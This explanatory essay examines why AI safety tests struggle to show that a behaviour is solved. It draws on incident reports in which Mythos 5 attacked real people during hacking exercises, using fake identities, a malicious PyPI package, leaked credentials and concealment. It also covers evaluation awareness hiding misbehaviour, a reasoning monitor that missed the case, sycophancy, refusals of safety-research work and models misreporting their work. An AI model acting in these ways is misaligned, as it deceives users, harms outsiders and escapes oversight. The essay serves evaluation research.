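Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has a useful one. One success is enough to prove an ability, but a failure may only mean that the model needed a better prompt, better tools or more time. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem before the release of Mythos 5, when it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and the tasks were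 not hard enough to give a bound. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

The third claim is about alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. This definition comes from *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. An alignment test has to establish what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, which AISI considers a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what the model can do.

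A clean result for one behaviour also doesn't show that a model behaves as intended in other ways. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do the work, which a company that needed the research would not consider intended behaviour.

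### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI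 released it because the quantitative results were good.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning everyone to the previous version on Monday.

The user trial had much the same flaw as the training. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Measuring whether people like a model's answers can't show that it has learned to please them, just as testing a network at a second hospital can't show that it detects chest tubes if the patients there have them too.

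Unlike the X-ray developers, OpenAI had a second source of evidence, its testers' doubts, which correctly suggested a problem. These doubts were vague, and a company that held back every model on such grounds would release very little. But the testers could notice any kind of problem, including those the metrics weren't designed to measure. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

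### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. An agent (a model that works by itself over many steps) had to find a protected piece of data on the network. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to see the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

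In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

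Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for other agents on how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI also acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. In other runs, the agent broke the rules even when it had the instructions it needed.

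Anthropic has reported four similar incidents. In each, a Claude model doing a security exercise had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The most worrying one again involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

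Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing did not warn of misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of the two faults it blames, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. A preview version of Mythos, for example, had used low-level access to a computer's processes to look for user credentials. The pre-release work had therefore found these faults but badly underestimated how severe they could become. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

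### Right answers, wrong actions

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its targets were part of the simulation. If it had simply been misled, the incident would be the result of bad test design, and better information would have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

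With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. After the researchers added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Even so, these models would have scored well on a safety test made up of questions, for judgement that they did not apply when they acted.

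Anthropic found a similar gap in its own incident. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that Mythos 5 took 79% of the pieces of evidence as signs of a real system when it was shown them singly and out of context, but only 1% of the same evidence during the incident.

Mythos 5's reasoning errors also tended to favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer's project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They infer a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour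 of finishing the task. Much of their evidence comes from what the models wrote, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour, so the mismatch between answers and actions is better supported than the explanation for it.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

The AISI team wrote 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models on them to find out how common the behaviour is. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason, taken from the model's written reasoning, for not going through with an attack.

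| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
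| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is mostly due to obstacles it met or expected, such as trouble opening an account, so its score partly measures ability. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past those obstacles, and OpenAI's two later models did attack in 7% and 32% of runs.

Opus 5.5's score has a different problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of these runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, and models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't be confident that the newer models would refrain from attacking when they don't suspect an alignment test.

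A simple model shows how much this could hide. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't recognise the test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = (1 − q) × r

In the worst case, if q is 0.9, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true r of 10%. But a model that recognises a test might have behaved well anyway, in which case the measured rate is about right. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from the measured rate alone, and scoring only the tenth of runs in which the model didn't recognise the test would leave few runs, probably unusual ones.

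Tests can also overstate how often a model would behave unsafely. A model that correctly works out that its targets are simulated might attack them because nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that the attacks still broke the limits of the task. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them.

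XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic has some experimental support for the training explanation, since its analysis of its own incidents found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. AISI says it can't confidently credit alignment, because awareness of being tested rose at the same time. Both probably played a part, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributed.

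### METR's review of a low-risk claim

Anthropic bases its broadest safety claim on many such results. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of mid-July. The previous report had said "very low". Anthropic argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

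Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

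The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

A claim that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and it depends on accurate tests of those capabilities. METR had already failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities with its 38 tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up its own development, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

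### Which causes carry over from perception?

The evidence is strongest for distribution shift. Anthropic's audits did not contain the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, much as ImageNet contained few chairs lying on beds. Results also vary widely between simulations. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. In Anthropic's own version of the PyPI incident, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, the same two models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. The two teams did not count exactly the same actions, but most of the difference probably comes from the design of the exercises, so neither figure should be read as the models' general rate of misbehaviour.

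Tests can also miss failures that are rare overall but common in particular circumstances. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of security exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. An audit of 1,000 exercises from the same pool would have had only a 4% chance of including a harmful run. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. As with Waymo and school buses, the useful failure rate is the rate per encounter with the difficult situation.

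The evidence for shortcuts is more indirect. Nearly every security exercise in training is simulated, so a model that assumed all of them were would almost always be right, and would be wrong only when it could do real damage. Such a shortcut would fit the behaviour of Mythos 5, but Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and found no definitive one. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on. Evaluation awareness works more clearly like a shortcut, because a model can use signs of a test to produce the behaviour that testers want.

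ImageNet's replication found little adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of a test makes its scores misleading, and these cases add no direct evidence of it in safety tests. The leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified are a different fault, closer to the case in which retinal photographs of the same patient appeared in both training and test sets. OpenAI's user trial misled the company the first time it was used, so overuse was not the cause. Adaptive overfitting may still occur when a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety scores, which is why Anthropic's use of a test kept out of training is useful.

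Both companies responded to these failures as Waymo did to its own, by adding the known case to their tests. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic's pre-release tests include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic says that it did not anticipate the incidents when designing its tests and that other gaps probably remain. It has also checked its monitoring against the same incidents, though, as with Waymo's repairs, success on a known incident is little evidence of success on the next one. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the incidents reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

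### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that people can tell a language model what they want, whereas nobody could instruct a classifier from 2015 to ignore the grass behind the cow. With Mythos 5, adding one section of instructions reduced attacks from every observed run to three in 25. That is a large effect, although with so few runs the true rate after the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. AISI put the instruction in a summary, whereas an operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. AISI's original agents had no explicit instruction to avoid social engineering, so adding one may be the easiest way to fix part of the problem.

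Language models also learn from far more varied material than the networks that failed on beaches and in other hospitals. In image recognition, broad training restored much of the lost accuracy, but it helped most with kinds of picture that were in the training data. Language models' training data contains a vast number of answered questions and perhaps far fewer examples of an agent honestly giving up after thirty hours on an impossible task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Their results fit that idea, but they lacked the information about training needed to test it.

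A sceptic could add that people remember the perception cases because they failed, and that the same is true of the AI safety cases. Mythos 5 was the worst model in both AISI's and Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew of. It argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and the normal safeguards are on. Its misuse filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

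The objection is good and rules out any claim that safety tests usually mislead. In medical imaging, reviewers could collect every study with both internal and external results, and they found that about half of the algorithms lost little or no performance on external data. A similar review of language models would need rates of misbehaviour measured the same way before release and in use. The objection doesn't make the failures harmless, though, and some of them happened outside tests. The update that made a model flatter people reached ordinary users. Anthropic itself cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, after he rejected its code.

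Safety tests are also less reliable than perception tests, partly because some users deliberately look for a model's weak points, whereas changes in lighting and weather aren't aimed at a classifier's. If one prompt in 1,000 gets a forbidden answer, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The average failure rate on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will succeed. Developers hire people to attack their models before release, but these testers can't try everything that millions of users will.

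Evaluation awareness also undermines the remedy that worked in medicine, which was to test the model at another hospital. A model may recognise a second safety test as a test too, even if another organisation wrote it. Some models also say during real use that they seem to be in a simulation, so they don't always tell tests from real use, but Mythos 5 shows that this confusion can't be relied on as a safeguard.

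Tests of safe behaviour may also have no clear right answer to score against. Radiologists disagreed about pneumonia, but a patient either had it or did not, whereas no comparable fact settles where warmth becomes flattery. Users in OpenAI's trial preferred the answers that OpenAI later withdrew. This is a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, who found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks' creators defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the results. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

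Safety is an especially broad quality to measure. A "safety" benchmark might contain dangerous questions that a model should refuse, questions about ethics, or simulated jobs with a chance to cheat, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, Mythos 5 could correctly answer an ethics question by saying that an attack would harm a real person, and then carry out the attack.

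## What evidence would justify calling a safety-relevant behaviour solved?

Nobody can test the claim "the model no longer deceives users" until the developer states which behaviour it means, under which conditions of use, how often failures may still occur, and which version it tested. A few thousand ordinary tests can support a claim about fairly common failures. For rarer ones, researchers extrapolate from small samples or replay real conversations with the new model. In OpenAI's trials, replaying conversations predicted most failure rates to within a factor of two to five, but one prediction was off by a factor of 21. Methods that estimate accuracy without using the right answers mostly failed where models relied on shortcuts.

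### Writing a claim that can turn out false

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies to language models what engineers have long asked of conventional software. The developer has to define what counts as a failure, who or what judges it, and the unit of use, such as one response or one hour of work. It also has to describe the mix of requests that the claim covers, because two people using the same model can run into its faults at very different rates. The claim about deception might then become:

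> In ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, GPT-5.4 misleads the user about its use of tools in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 responses (95% confidence). A fixed grading program that can read the model's reasoning judges each response.

This claim is much narrower, and it is false. OpenAI measured about 207 such responses per 100,000 after releasing GPT-5.4. Someone could still have defended the vague claim after that measurement by replying that this wasn't really deception.

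A small test might not have exposed the problem. By the rule of three, zero failures in 1,000 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. A model with GPT-5.4's actual failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in eight.

The grader's mistakes also affect the estimate. If it catches only half of the deceptive responses, the upper limit on the deception rate after a clean record doubles to 0.6%. If it wrongly flags one honest response in 1,000, it will flag about 100 responses per 100,000 from a model that never deceives, ten times the claimed limit.

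Zhao also separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they will cause failures. People looking for faults rightly pick hard cases, so the failure rate they measure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The number of faults repaired is also a poor guide. In a classic study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 of those would prevent one failure in 50 years, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

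### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Measuring the rate of a rare failure by ordinary sampling takes a very large number of tests. The standard error of a measured rate p is about √(p/n), where n is the number of tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes 10 million tests to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate.

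Testers need fewer runs if they test risky cases more often and then correct for the oversampling. If one kind of question makes up 1% of real use but half of the tests, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This works well when failures cluster. In one maths problem with changeable numbers, Kim and colleagues found that about 82% of a small OpenAI model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns where such clusters are and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It also distinguished a model with a failure rate of 0.025% from one with a rate of 0.061%. But the method was tested on maths problems whose every version the researchers could list, which is impossible for everything people might type into a chatbot.

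*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a single request. The method samples answers from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweights them to match the original. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. The paper also reports that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording may not hold for another.

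The choice of prompts matters just as much when testers generate them artificially. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts. They present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions and warn against reading them as how often these answers occur in actual use.

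Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst results in a small sample. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In many cases, the highest score to expect among n queries grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

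ψ_max(n) ≈ a + b ln n

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores, then extend the line to a larger number of queries. If the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour in 0.01% of tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it in 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of misuse for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous query, the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but too rough to show that a model meets a risk limit close to the forecast.

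The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. People who want to misuse a model change their approach when it fails, and the forecasts don't account for that. The researchers also didn't test the method on deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the sample, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries.

### Replaying real conversations

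OpenAI has built tests from real usage instead of invented prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model then checks the reply for one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real replies to see how well the test results predicted them. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

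Replayed conversations also look much less like evaluations than conventional tests do. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The table shows five forms of dishonesty, in cases per 100,000 replies. The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

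| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading users about its use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting what work it has completed | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay correctly predicted that misleading statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts and fake searches would become rarer, but both became more common. The forecast for fake searches was the worst of the 20, too low by a factor of 21.

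Over three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than that baseline in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. However, it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a developer most needs a warning. For disallowed content, such as hate or violence, the replay predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes that large over the three releases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted seven.

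Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which kept people's use of the model the same, and traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Better engineering can therefore fix much of the problem, though even with perfect software the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Other gaps are harder to close. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and programmers who use OpenAI's models through its coding tool or their own software. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and old conversations contain no examples of a tool introduced with the new model. The same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome. If it can't detect some form of deception, that form will be missing from both,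 and the forecast will look accurate.

Replaying is especially difficult when a model works with files and programs, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. The team used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When this second model had access to the original files and records, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair did no better than chance. This is encouraging, but realistic sessions are only a first step towards accurately forecasting rare failures in such work.

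Outsiders can't normally see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most connected with agents, which the old chats hardly cover. An outside group could use WildChat to find a common problem in conversation, but not to show that an agent is safe.

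### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

After release, a developer sees many inputs but learns the correct answer for only a few of them. A hospital, for example, may not find out for months whether a patient had the disease, or may never find out. Several methods therefore try to estimate accuracy from a model's own outputs.

One of them, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled images to set a confidence threshold (*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025). If a classifier is right on 90% of the labelled images, the team picks the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 70% of the new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The estimate is good as long as the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

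A classifier can be confidently wrong. At a new hospital, it might label nearly every X-ray "healthy" with high confidence, and an accuracy estimate based on that confidence would be high. Deng and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the predictions are spread across the categories. Measures that combine both signals generally did better than confidence alone, but they can become unreliable when the categories are very unequal in size, since a classifier that labels nearly everyone healthy may then be right.

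Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They checked whether each method ranked the models in roughly the order of their true accuracy, and counted it as effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. On small photographs with artificial corruptions, nine of the ten methods were effective. The results were very different on three datasets with strong misleading correlations, where the researchers tested each model on a group that goes against the pattern:

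| Dataset | Group tested | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds pictured on land | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | Ill white women, on chest X-rays | 1 of 10 |

Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women. The models learned to use sex as a shortcut and labelled blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so the errors could not be spotted from low confidence. On Waterbirds, one method ranked the worst models highest (correlation −0.96). The only method that worked there compares average confidence on new and familiar images, but it had a correlation of −0.75 on CheXpert. A team could not have known in advance which method to trust.

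These are hard cases, because each test set contains only the group most likely to expose the shortcut. But no method worked on either of the two camera-trap datasets, which contain ordinary pictures from new sites. Estimates made without labels are useful for blur and noise, but a team that suspects a shortcut still has to label some new examples.

An easier task for a monitoring program is to raise an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) trains a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of one. The program samples many versions of the model and measures how much their predictions differ from the main model's. It records the largest disagreement on each of many batches of familiar data, and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch exceeds nearly all of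 those. It doesn't need to keep the training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to store.

The team chooses the false-alarm rate. At 5%, weekly checks on unchanged data would produce two or three false alarms a year. Nguyen and colleagues tested the program on images and on hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report that it detected harmful changes about as well as established methods and seldom reacted to harmless ones. Their proof that it does so depends on assumptions about how the data changes. The sampled versions share everything except the last layer, so if they all rely on the same shortcut, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

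### Who has to collect the evidence?

Other kinds of evidence come from new tests, early users and past failures.

| Evidence | What it can detect | Main cost or limit | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected test | A score that depends on leaked answers or quirks of the old test | New examples and careful labelling | An outside body that keeps the test private |
| Staged release | Failures in real use that nobody thought to test for | Delay, and risk to the first users | The developer |
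| Incident reports | Rare failures among all users | Unreported cases, and often no count of uses | Users and developers, with a regulator to collect the reports |
| Checks after a repair | The return of a known failure | Little money, but a narrow result | The developer, then an outsider who varies the case |

A newly collected test is the most independent check on a developer's score. In NIST's face recognition tests, for example, companies can't tune their algorithms to the photographs because they never see them. Such tests are hard to build well. When ImageNet was replicated, a small bias in choosing the pictures caused much of the drop in accuracy. Having people take the same test helps distinguish a harder set of examples from a worse model. A language model may still recognise a private test as a test and behave differently than it would in deployment.

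A staged release shows how a model behaves in real use, but only with the people who get access first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model got around restrictions in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI then replayed a small number of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

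OpenAI restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The replays covered only known failures, and they were not exact because the model doesn't always act the same way twice and the team could not rebuild every environment perfectly. The monitored use afterwards is stronger evidence, but outsiders would need to know how many sessions it covered to calculate a rate of circumvention.

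Incident reports can reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, which no affordable test would. But they usually don't include total use, so a fall in reports may only mean that fewer people are using the feature or complaining about it. Unlike a voluntary scheme, a regulator can require companies to report both incidents and total use. The numbers also have to be public, and NHTSA has withheld them for Waymo's school-bus incidents.

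A developer would therefore need several of these kinds of evidence before calling a behaviour solved. Replayed conversations or another representative sample can be used to measure the failure rate. A staged release can reveal failures missing from the sample, and an outside test can check whether the developer's graders and examples are sound.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

No amount of evidence can cover conditions that have not arisen yet. A model might pass a million replayed conversations and then fail when its developer connects it to a new tool, or when users find a new purpose for it. This rules out any claim that a behaviour is solved everywhere and for good.

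A developer can limit the claim to the conditions it has tested and withdraw it when those conditions change. When Waymo took its cars off freeways, for example, its evidence for city streets was still valid. Zhao also treats a change in the model, its settings or its use as a reason to reassess the evidence.

For this to work, the developer has to notice the change and be able to stop the system. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update within days because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have recalled copies that people had downloaded. A chatbot's operating conditions are also harder to limit than a car's, since users can type anything. Zhao wants separate arguments for safety and security, and the security argument would have to cover deliberate attacks.

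If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer can't wait for an incident to disprove the claim that a behaviour is solved, because withdrawing the claim wouldn't undo the harm. The developer needs evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, or that barriers outside the model would stop it, and has to retest both with every more capable version.
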